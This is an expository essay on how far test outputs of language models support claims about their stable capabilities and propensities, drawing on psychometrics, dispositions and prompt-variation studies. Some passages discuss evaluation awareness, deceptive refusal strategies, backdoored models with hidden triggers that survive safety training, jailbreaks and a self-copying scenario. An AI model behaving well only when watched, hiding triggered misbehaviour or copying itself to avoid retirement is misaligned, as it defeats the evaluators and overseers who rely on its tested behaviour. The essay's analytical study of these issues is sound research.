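# Inferring stable properties of AI models from behaviour under specific conditions

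## What is observed in a test and what is inferred from it

A language model is a computer program that continues or answers text. People test such models by giving them questions or tasks, recording the outputs and drawing a conclusion. Some conclusions are about skill (the model can find security flaws in software), and others are about conduct (the model is honest, or averse to risk, or safe to leave alone with a company's email). The conclusion nearly always covers more than the test did, because the tester has seen only some outputs, produced with particular wordings, settings and tools, but describes the model in general. Psychologists had the same problem inferring lasting traits from test answers long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

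### Where an output comes from

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training and unchanged by ordinary use. Given some text, software uses the weights to compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Raising a setting called the temperature makes less likely tokens come up more often, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Even at temperature zero, a model run on a company's servers can produce different text from the same input, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

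For each set of conditions, a model has a probability distribution over outputs, p(output | weights, conditions). The conditions are everything besides the weights that shapes an output, including the prompt, any standing instructions, the conversation so far, the sampling settings, the tools and the software around the model. Each run of a test under the same conditions is one draw from the same distribution. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) warns psychologists against analysing a thousand such runs as if they were a thousand participants. The runs all share one set of weights and one training history, so this analysis makes the error margins far too narrow.

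### Four things that "the model" can mean

In the narrowest sense, the model is the weights, but hardly anyone interacts with the weights alone. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that users deal with a service that bundles the weights with default settings and instructions.

In a second sense, "the model" means the weights together with a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update had restored some outdated instructions, including a line about reflecting the tone of the post that Grok was answering. The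 update was live for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying language model. This is the company's account of its own failure, and it omits that a few lines of text were enough to produce the posts with these weights. The posts are evidence about the weights and the instructions in combination, and don't show how the same weights behave without those lines or how other weights behave with them.

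An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information, gives it tools and memory, and turns its text into actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare two inputs set at the same imaginary company. In the first, a model reads a short description saying that its weights will be retired tomorrow, and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. In the second, an agent receives a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade in the middle of lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy. The weights could be identical in both cases, but nearly everything else differs, including what the system can do next.

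Finally, a product can change while keeping its name. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning; a bug had kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour; and the company had added an instruction to keep messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the new instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The API, which programmers use to send requests to the model directly, was unaffected. Someone who tested Claude through the API that spring would have got sound results but would not have seen the problems that users of the product were having.

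These differences are routine. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt, which is updated periodically, and that these updates do not apply to the API. OpenAI's developer documentation warns that even snapshots (dated releases) within one model family can give different results. Philosophers who ask where a mind could be, if anywhere, divide the system in other ways. The candidates in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) include the weights, a single processor running them, a single conversation, and a persona, meaning the character that the model presents.

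### Forty-five cautious answers out of fifty

Without further assumptions, test outputs support few conclusions about a model, as an invented example shows. A tester offers a model a choice between $400 for certain and a 50% chance of $1,000, with the certain sum listed first. The gamble is worth $500 on average, so taking the $400 is the cautious answer. The tester runs the prompt 50 times, each in a fresh conversation with the same settings, and gets the cautious answer 45 times.

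The best estimate of the model's rate of caution on this prompt is 90%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. If 5,000 more runs gave the same proportion, the interval would shrink to roughly 89% to 91%, and the tester would know the rate for this prompt very precisely.

Suppose a second prompt differs from the original only in listing the gamble first, and two models are tested on both prompts. One model picks the certain sum with probability 0.9 wherever it is listed. The other picks whichever option is listed first, also with probability 0.9. On the original prompt, where the certain sum comes first, the two models have the same distribution of answers, so no number of runs could tell them apart. On the second prompt, the first model picks the certain sum 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time, and a dozen runs would probably show the difference.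 It may be reasonable to expect the same result on the second prompt as on the first, but that expectation depends on a belief about which features of a prompt matter to the model, and repeating the first prompt does not test that belief.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this difficulty with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each also fits the made-up predicate "grue", which applies to emeralds examined before some date if they are green and to those examined later if they are blue. The two descriptions fit the same observations but disagree about emeralds examined after that date. Similarly, "prefers certain gains" and "prefers the first option" can both fit a model's observed choices, but here a tester can run a case where they predict different choices.

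The arithmetic of repeated runs makes the same point in another way. Suppose the tester wants the average rate of caution over all prompts of this kind, and tries N of them, R times each. In the formula that Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, apply to coding problems, the variance of the resulting score is

(A + B/R) / N

where A is the variance of the true rates from prompt to prompt and B is the average variance from run to run within a prompt. More runs shrink only B/R. Say that A is 0.09 and B is 0.12, both invented. Fifty runs of one prompt then give a standard error of about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 5,050 runs of that prompt give 0.30 again. Fifty different prompts with one run each cost no more than the first design and bring the error down to about 0.065. There is a worse problem with using a single prompt, which is that the data contain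 no information about A, so the tester cannot even work out how uncertain the result is.

Zhou and colleagues measured the two parts for 16 models on 99 programming problems, using two prompt templates and running each problem five times per template. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one. These figures come from one benchmark at a fairly low temperature. Repetition would narrow the interval more on problems of medium difficulty, but no amount of it would remove A on any benchmark.

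### Terms for what a test measures

The tester wants to find a stable property, a feature of the model that lets one predict its behaviour across a stated range of conditions, including untested ones. The two main kinds are capabilities and propensities. A capability is what a model can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define it roughly as what the model would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable circumstances. A model can therefore have the capability to explain how to pick a lock even if it declines every request to do so. What "can" and "would if it tried" mean for a language model is a separate philosophical question. A propensity is what a model tends to do when several courses are open to it, such as taking the certain $400. One clear success is strong evidence of a capability, but establishing a propensity requires evidence of how often the model behaves that way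 and under what conditions.

Psychologists also distinguish traits from states. A trait is a tendency that lasts across situations, such as a model's preference for guaranteed gains both when booking travel and when playing chess. A state is a disposition in one situation. For example, the same model might become cautious for the rest of a conversation that began with a story about fraud. Lin notes that human personality traits are remarkably consistent over months and years, but the evidence for models is less clear. Lin cites work by Huang and colleagues in which the questionnaire scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, stayed steady for about four months, although a prompt that assigned the model a different personality could change them immediately.

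A test's reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when repeated in equally acceptable ways. A bathroom scale is unreliable if it shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it. Lin distinguishes stability over repeated occasions, agreement between equivalent wordings, and coherence among several questions about the same thing. A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. At temperature zero, the 50 runs above might have agreed almost perfectly, but that agreement would not have shown how the model would respond to the reordered prompt.

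Construct validity is how far a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. That property, the "construct", is something nobody can observe directly, such as caution or mathematical skill. If the model in the example was only choosing the first option, the test had no construct validity as a test of caution, however consistent its results were. Lin compares such a case to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time. Evidence for construct validity comes partly from how scores on different tests correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. Models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and scores on the two should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a geography quiz. Otherwise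 the scores may reflect only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

Researchers can split the differences between scores into variance components, the shares due to each source. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each. For the originality of the ideas, the model accounted for 41% of the variance, the prompt for 36% and repeated runs for 11%, and the remaining 12% came from particular prompts suiting particular models. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% and repeated runs for 34%. So the choice of prompt can affect one measure a great deal and another very little, even when both come from the same outputs. The shares also depend on which prompts and models the researchers chose, and "the model" here meant the service with its default settings.

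Researchers use generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, to estimate how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others that they consider equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows that, for models that grade language learners, researchers have to specify prompts, models and runs as separate sources of variation before they can begin the calculation. The method cannot estimate the effect of a source that the study did not vary.

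### The steps of the inference

Between the 45 cautious answers and the sentence "this model is risk-averse" lie several inferences, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Step | In the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From these outputs to this prompt | The model takes the certain sum about 90% of the time on this wording | Enough independent runs with unchanged settings |
| From this prompt to similar prompts | It does so whatever the order, the sums and the phrasing | A varied sample of prompts, and a rule for what counts as similar |
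| From similar prompts to other situations | It is also cautious about medical advice and about deleting files | Tests in those situations, and grounds for thinking that one tendency lies behind them all |
| From test situations to real use | It is cautious as an agent in charge of a customer's account | Observation of the whole system at work, with its scaffold, its users and any human checks |
| From this version to later versions | Next year's release will be cautious too | New tests after each change, or a record of successful predictions about earlier changes |

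Even the second step, which looks modest, can fail in part. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Recht and colleagues rebuilt it using the original collection method, and image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same. Claims about which classifier was better therefore held for the new pictures, but claims about how good each one was did not. Similarly, a tester who cannot defend the claim that a model is "cautious 90% of the time" may still be able to defend the claim that it is "more cautious than its predecessor", given enough prompts to compare the two.

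The third and fourth steps correspond to two assumptions that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify in questionnaires about AI safety. The first is that behaviour generalises across situations, and the second is that a bare model's answers carry over to the same model inside a scaffold. Either could be true without the other. For example, a model might be equally cautious in every kind of written dilemma but reckless once it can use a command line.

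Reynolds's main argument is that evidence for each step separately is not necessarily evidence for the whole. In one of his examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for cases itself. Both figures can be right while a fifth of the final memos are defective, because the application overlooks a decisive case on 20% of requests and neither study measured omissions. Apart from their legal subject, the studies have little in common. Reynolds proposes writing down the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period for each result, then checking whether the end of one step matches the beginning of the next. Some vendors skipped that check and advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations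 (invented or false content) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues, cited by Reynolds, later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Not every decision requires the full sequence. A law firm that wants to use such an application for two kinds of request can sample its own requests, let its lawyers review the drafts as usual and count the defects that remain. The firm would learn what it needs to know, but its count would not be evidence of whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning. The count would also hold only for the configuration tested, including the model snapshot, the database index and the instructions to reviewers, so the firm would have reason to count again if any of these changed.

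## What it means for a model to have a property

A model may have the property that it would write a phishing email if asked, even if nobody has ever asked it to. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, because it concerns how a thing would respond to conditions that may never occur. The standard example is fragility, since a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Capabilities and propensities both look like dispositions, and philosophers have spent decades working out what it takes to have a disposition and how a test for one can mislead.

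### Fragile glasses and filtered chatbots

On the simple conditional analysis, an object is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if and only if it would give R if S happened. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a model is disposed to write phishing emails if it would write one when asked. One could then test for a disposition simply by supplying the stimulus and watching the response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample to this analysis, all of which have counterparts in language models.

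A fragile glass wrapped in packing material can survive a blow and still be fragile, because the packing only masks its disposition to break. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin discuss a content filter that blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. Real filters miss some harmful outputs, but with a perfect one no user would get a phishing email, while anyone who ran the same weights without the filter might. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs and lacks only the ability to use it in that deployment. Evaluation awareness can similarly mask a propensity if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test.

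In other cases the stimulus itself removes the disposition. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power whenever a conductor touches the wire, so that any test by touch would find it dead. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) adds the example of a fragile glass that a sorcerer will harden with a spell the moment anything strikes it. Such dispositions are called "finkish". A prompt cannot remove a disposition from a model's weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use, but it can remove one from a service. If a company sends every message that mentions viruses to a weaker model, someone who asks about viruses to test the service for dangerous knowledge of biology will be testing the weaker model, not the one that handles other messages. Martin's device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live when a conductor touches it. Similarly, a chatbot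 whose weights contain nothing about yesterday's election may answer a question about it correctly because the question triggers a web search that adds the results to the prompt.

Finally, something other than the property can produce the same response. In another of Lewis's examples, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a man who hates styrofoam tears it apart whenever he hears one being struck. In Harding and Sharadin's version for models, a model is told to output 57 whatever the question and is then asked for 23 + 34. Its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

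Lewis repairs the simple analysis by requiring a disposition to have a causal basis, some intrinsic property B of the object. The object is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if, were S to happen and the object to keep B for long enough, S and B together would cause R. This handles the sorcerer case, because the glass would have broken if it had kept its molecular structure, but not the packing case, where the glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break. Sungho Choi and others defend the simple analysis by specifying the stimulus more exactly. On their view, the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, rather than simply when struck.

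Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and deny that an agent has such dispositions by itself. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none of them can do so alone. Barack and Jaegle hold that intelligence likewise belongs to an agent together with its context, because performance drops sharply when the agent leaves the setting it is adapted to. On this view, a programming agent's weights, scaffold and tools would jointly have the disposition to fix bugs. Barack and Jaegle accept, however, that the battery has its own disposition to drive a current through any wire attached to it. The weights may similarly have narrower dispositions that they bring to every scaffold. A tester doesn't have to settle this question if the claim names the system and the conditions. For example, it can be true that the weights, with no filter and no tools, write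 phishing emails when asked, but false that the company's app does.

### Success if it tried

Refusal training is harder to classify than a filter because the block on the phishing email is now inside the model's weights. Barack and Jaegle argue that a system cannot be the thing that blocks its own disposition. If they are right, a model that has learned to refuse is no longer disposed to write phishing emails on request. But a trick prompt (a "jailbreak") may still get it to write a competent one, so the model seems able to write them. Ability therefore needs a different conditional, and Harding and Sharadin replace "if asked" with "if it tried".

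They need a sense of trying that does not presuppose a mind. Roughly, they define a model as able to do X if there is some set of conditions in which, across many tasks of the relevant kind, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever that output is best explained as directed at X. The phrase "best explained as directed at X" replaces "trying", and they offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

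A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when "+" becomes "plus". A model instructed to say 57 fails the first test because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. A model instructed to give a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to say 57, but it fails the second test because its answer will change when only the wording has. A model whose sums are reliably one too high would pass both tests, since it would be trying to add but getting the wrong answer.

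An evaluator following this account writes many tasks, runs them under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying and counts successes among the rest. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result means little if the evaluator had to discard most of the outputs. The procedure would have caught a well-known error about BERT, an early language model that scored highly on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues, whose work they cite, found that most of this success could be explained by simple shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. Performance fell on new examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

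The distinction also clarifies what prompts do. On Harding and Sharadin's reading, a few worked examples in a prompt mainly get the model to attempt the intended task, while a request to reason step by step raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) may show an ability that models do not use under ordinary prompts. It examined whether three models offer solutions that do not work by cause and effect when they solve problems in stories and in practical tasks. In a separate check, the models produced such content in 80% to 87% of trials when the prompt explicitly asked for it. The check had 30 exploratory trials per model, which is enough to show that the models could produce the content but not to estimate how often they would do so under other prompts.

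Harding and Sharadin raise an objection to their own account. If training were so effective that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed *if* it tried, in which case the analysis wrongly implies that the model has the ability. The same problem arises for people, since someone might be able to dance but flail whenever they try. Harding and Sharadin are unsure that the conditional about the model is definitely true or false, because "trying" means so little here. They also offer an amendment, which is that the ability to do X requires some action that is practically available to the model and would amount to X. Availability depends on how much probability the model gives to outputs of that kind. With perfect training, that probability is close to zero under every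 prompt, so the model no longer has the ability.

This amendment gets the imagined case right but is in tension with the paper's claim that if a tiny amount of further training brings a behaviour back, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. A perfectly trained model could also regain the behaviour this way, so it would lack the ability according to the amendment but have it according to the retraining evidence. The word "able" probably covers two different facts here. No prompt makes the model produce hate speech, which is what matters to a company that keeps its weights private. But an hour of retraining does, which matters a great deal if the company is about to publish the weights.

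### Three standards for calling a score "reasoning"

It is much easier to tell whether a model has added two numbers correctly than to say what would count as reasoning, and putting "reasoning" in a benchmark's name does not settle the question. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts from psychology of what makes a test valid, which require quite different evidence.

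Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network" of relations to other constructs and to observable results. A researcher who wanted to call a score "reasoning" would have to specify this network before writing the test. Freiesleben uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is a broad ability made up of narrower tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or judging syllogisms. Each task needs its own benchmark, with representative items that the models have not seen in training, and its scores should agree with those from other benchmarks for the same task. The reasoning score is a weighted average over the tasks. Across many models, it should correlate with scores for working memory, as the theory predicts, and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence.

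Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, shifted the focus from the construct to the use of the score. On this inferential account, validity depends on adequate support for each step from the score to the interpretation or decision based on it. Someone who chose a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score would have to defend the scoring, the choice of items, and the inferences from those items to reasoning in general and from reasoning in general to tax forms. Validity also depends on the consequences of relying on the score. Freiesleben objects that this account does little to explain what reasoning *is*, and he notes that Kane himself relied on networks for theoretical constructs of this kind.

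Under the causal account that Denny Borsboom and colleagues published in 2004, a test measures a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. To call a score a measure of reasoning, a researcher would have to show that reasoning exists in the models and that the scores vary because it varies. Research on the internals of models has found mechanisms for narrow abilities, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris. Freiesleben thinks this is far from finding a mechanism for reasoning, and he recommends the network account as the best one available.

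Freiesleben's choice is sensible for a field that hasn't agreed on what its terms mean, but it has a drawback. The correlations in a network hold across a population of models, so they describe how models differ from one another. They could all match the predictions even if one model owed its score to memorised answers, or because larger models do better at nearly everything. When they don't match, the reason isn't obvious. Freiesleben cites studies in which language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the benchmarks are bad or the human theory doesn't fit models, and he would suspect the benchmarks first.

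### Mischel's challenge and what became of it

Psychologists have also disagreed about whether people have stable traits to measure. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research and found that trait questionnaires seldom correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. Behaviour in one situation predicted behaviour in another about as poorly. In the 1920s, for example, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that honesty in one setting was only weakly related to honesty in another. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variance, and Mischel's critics had to explain how traits were useful if they could predict no more than that.

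Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 by showing that single acts predict each other poorly but that averages over many days predict other averages well. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer pointed out that the effects of situations in some of social psychology's most famous experiments were only about 0.40 when put on the same scale. Mischel, working with Yuichi Shoda, later found another kind of consistency among children at a summer camp. One child was regularly aggressive when teased by other children but not when warned by an adult, and another showed the opposite pattern.

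Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, draw on this tradition and write a person's behaviour as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is the person's stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise. On this picture a trait is the centre of a spread of momentary states. In one study of Reddit posts that they cite, 72% to 74% of the variance in trait-related behaviour lay within persons, leaving roughly 27% between them. If the occasions are independent, the expected correlation between two averages, each over n occasions, is

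0.27 / (0.27 + 0.73/n)

This is 0.27 for single occasions, close to Mischel's figure, and 0.88 for averages over 20 occasions. Mischel was therefore right that single acts are hard to predict, though his critics were right that average behaviour is stable. Psychologists have largely settled on a view like this, but they still disagree about where the stable differences come from. Similarly, "risk-averse" could accurately describe a model's average behaviour over hundreds of decisions but poorly predict what it will do with a particular customer's account.

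### Where models differ from people

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, adapt a formula of this type to benchmark scores. A model's score on a question is its underlying ability on that question, plus separate shifts due to the phrasing, to settings such as temperature, and to context such as the system prompt, plus noise. They criticise evaluators for assuming, as in human testing, that all these shifts are random and cancel out. For models, the shifts are often systematic. A benchmark usually phrases each question only one way, so even a very long test doesn't average over phrasings of the same question.

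Averaging also requires deciding what to average over. Jo and Wilson define ability as the mean over "natural" phrasings, because without a rule like this its value is undetermined. One could add ten points to the ability, subtract ten from the effect of phrasing and predict the same scores. For a person, ordinary life roughly determines which situations count. But a model works for many users at once, under system prompts its developer has never seen, so the tester has to choose the range of conditions and state it.

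There is also less reason to assume that a single τ exists. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, objects to describing models as if each had one character, since prompts can make the same model play many roles. Actors also play many roles, but others can learn what they are like from their lives outside those roles. It is less clear which of a model's outputs would count as out of role, or whether the trait is better attributed to the persona than to the model. Kovač and colleagues, cited in Zare's *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), found that the ranking of simulated characters by the values they express becomes less stable as conversations get longer.

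Stable descriptions of models may still work. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether one underlying set of beliefs could account for a model's different outputs. It found that early models were not necessarily coherent enough for this, but that highly capable ones were, and that describing them as having beliefs predicted their behaviour well. Models are also easier to study than people in one respect, because a tester can give a model exactly the same context a thousand times and then change one word. This separates ε from s(X) far more cleanly than any human experiment could, since a person can't be put in exactly the same situation twice.

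### Same outputs, different systems

Even perfect data of this kind would not settle which properties a model has. For any finite set of test prompts, one can describe a second system that matches the model on all of them and behaves differently on every other prompt. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The cautious model and the one that favoured whichever option came first were a small example, because they gave the same answers to the original prompt.

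Most of these imaginary twins are too contrived to worry about, but Zare lists some that are realistic. A model that refuses a harmful request may have a stable representation of the value at stake, or a refusal mechanism that responds to certain words. It may be reacting to signs that it is being evaluated, taking a shortcut that training happened to reward, or following a deceptive strategy. All five would produce the same refusal in the test but could lead to different behaviour outside it. Hubinger and colleagues, whom Zare cites, deliberately trained models to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

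Reordering the options would distinguish caution from a habit of picking the first one. But such a test works only for rival explanations that someone has thought of, and a secret trigger can be practically impossible to guess. Successful predictions also help. Each time a simple description such as "prefers certain gains" correctly predicts the answer to a new kind of question, the result rules out any rival that would have predicted a different answer, and the remaining rivals tend to need more and more special exceptions. Knowing how the model was trained helps too, because a shortcut that training rewarded thousands of times is a more plausible explanation than one that nothing in the model's history would have produced.

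If two systems would behave identically under all conditions, no behavioural test can separate them. Harding and Sharadin accept this limit for their own test, and suggest that the difference between "genuine" understanding and sensitivity to word statistics may be one it cannot detect. Such differences don't matter for predicting outputs, but someone who wants to know why the outputs occur would have to look inside the model and intervene there.

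Zare proposes an experiment in which the researcher pushes a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) away from their usual values for some time and then stops. A model with a stable disposition should return to its earlier behaviour, even in new contexts that do not repeat the original instructions. A return alone would prove little, because almost any system drifts back when it is no longer pushed, and a bad disposition can be as stable as a good one. Zare therefore calls for a comparison model that behaves identically in the ordinary tests but acquired that behaviour differently, for example from a prompt instead of training. If both models recover in the same way, the experiment has failed to distinguish them.

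## Experiments that reword or reformat the same question

If a model really prefers sure gains, it should take the sure $400 whether the tester lists it first or second, writes the odds as "50%" or "one in two", or asks in English or Chinese. Researchers have tested many models by varying a question's wording, layout, option order or language while keeping its meaning fixed, then measuring how much the answers change.

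The early experiments mostly tested skills, because a question with a correct answer is easy to score. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Accuracy varied by as much as 76 percentage points, as Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues then tested paraphrases, collecting more than 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks, and found that the choice of paraphrase changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and adds the case of Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, whose accuracy was 9% with its worst prompt and 45 points higher with its best. These models are several generations old, so the figures are no guide to current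 ones.

### Surveys of a model's cultural values

Some researchers give language models surveys written for people and conclude that a model shares the outlook of a particular country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) identifies three assumptions behind such conclusions and tests them on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first, stability, is that the result doesn't depend on incidental features of the survey. The second, extrapolability, is that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can get a model to answer as people from a given culture would.

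The stability test used 180 multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, with human answers from 15 countries. The options ran either from "not at all important" to "very important" or in reverse, and the model replied with either the option's number alone or its full text. When all answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. A tester who found that a model's answers were closest to Japan's, say, might have found them closest to another country's if the options had been listed in reverse.

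This is good evidence against assigning a model a nationality based on one survey format. It is weaker evidence that models are less stable than people, because Khan and colleagues did not measure how much reversing the options would change human respondents' answers. The figure of 0.114 describes how much countries differ from each other. Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also depend on such details as the order of the options.

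A second test of stability used hiring decisions in place of direct questions. GPT-4o rewrote real cover letters in contrasting pairs, for example one letter with an individualist tone and one with a collectivist tone. There were 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede had described. The models then rated the letters while the researchers varied four things:

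| What varied | Dimensions with a significant shift, out of six | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 3 | 0.17 |
| A scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 5 | 0.09 |
| The role: hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 3 | 0.37 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or no reasons | 3 | 0.77 |

The effects in the second and third rows come from a different formula than the others, so only large differences between rows mean much. Some of the four changes also probably alter the question. A model that writes out reasons does more computation before it answers, and comparing two letters is a different task from judging one. Messing, whose method requires equivalent prompt variants, would count a change in reasoning or answer format as a separate factor. Reversing the options is a cleaner test because values do not depend on which end of the scale comes first.

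To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model fill in a 24-question values survey on behalf of its 13 countries. They clustered the countries using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then again using only some of them. With few dimensions, agreement between the two clusterings was close to chance. With more, it rose above 0.8 on an index where 1 means identical clusters. The human data showed much the same pattern, so the low agreement is at least partly due to the dimensions themselves, which are only loosely related among people too. The rise is also partly automatic, since a clustering on five dimensions shares most of its data with a clustering on six. And because each model answered for different countries, differences between models are mixed up with differences between countries. The results support only a modest warning that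 a model's score on individualism is a poor basis for guessing its scores on the other five dimensions.

In the steerability test, the models answered the opinion surveys on behalf of each of the 15 countries, and the researchers measured the distance between the models' answers and the human ones. With a prompt adapted from earlier work, the average distance from model to human was 6.14 times the average distance between one country and another. A program then used half of the questions and their human answers to search for a better prompt, which lowered the ratio to 1.94. Even then, a country's answers were closer on average to another country's than to those of a model told to imitate it. The format may explain part of this gap, because a national result summarises many people and tends to lie near the middle of the scale, while a model's single reply can lie at an end. The drop from 6.14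 to 1.94 shows that wording had a large effect, and anyone who tried only the first prompt would have badly underestimated how well these models can imitate national opinion.

### What a neutral option does

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known result from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who had given GPT-4o forced choices between saving lives in different countries. They had reported that the model valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues asked the same model about every pair of 11 countries, in both orders and three times over. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50.

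Khan and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its answers in response to the format and does not reveal a settled ranking of lives. The result rules out the claim that GPT-4o will state such a ranking however it is asked, but it doesn't show that the ranking is meaningless. Training may have taught the model to give the socially acceptable answer whenever one is available, and a forced choice could then reveal a weak tendency that the neutral option hides. A person might likewise say that all applicants are equal and still favour one group when made to choose. To decide between these readings, a tester would need to check whether the ranking predicts what the model does in new situations with no neutral option, such as dividing a relief budget.

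The paper describes its experiments as limited and acknowledges that the three assumptions may hold in particular circumstances. It recommends that researchers register their design in advance so that they can't pick the format that gives the most striking answer.

### Different signals of the same thing

To test whether a model treats Black and white users differently, a tester has to signal the user's race somehow. Studies typically use one signal, such as a first name, and describe the result as the effect of race. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four signals on the same requests for medical, salary and legal advice, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. The signals were a line of stored "memory" giving the user's name, a memory line stating the user's race and gender, a translation of the request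 into African American English, and an earlier conversation from a real user of the group in question, placed before the request.

For each of more than 14,000 requests, Tonneau and colleagues computed how far a signal of race moved the model's answer from its answer without one, then correlated these shifts. If the signals all measured the effect of race, two signals for the same group should produce similar shifts (psychologists call this convergent validity), and one signal for two different groups should produce distinguishable ones (discriminant validity). Instead, different signals for the same group correlated at about 0.66 on average, and the same signal for different groups at about 0.98, so the kind of signal affected the answers more than the group did.

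Three lists of names with almost no overlap produced nearly identical shifts, with a correlation of about 0.99, so a researcher who checked the result with a second list would have found it reliable. The shifts from names and from explicit descriptions correlated at 0.84, but both signals appeared in the same memory line, and the line itself may account for some of the correlation. Dialect correlated with the other signals at only about 0.49. On identical requests for legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals pointed to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

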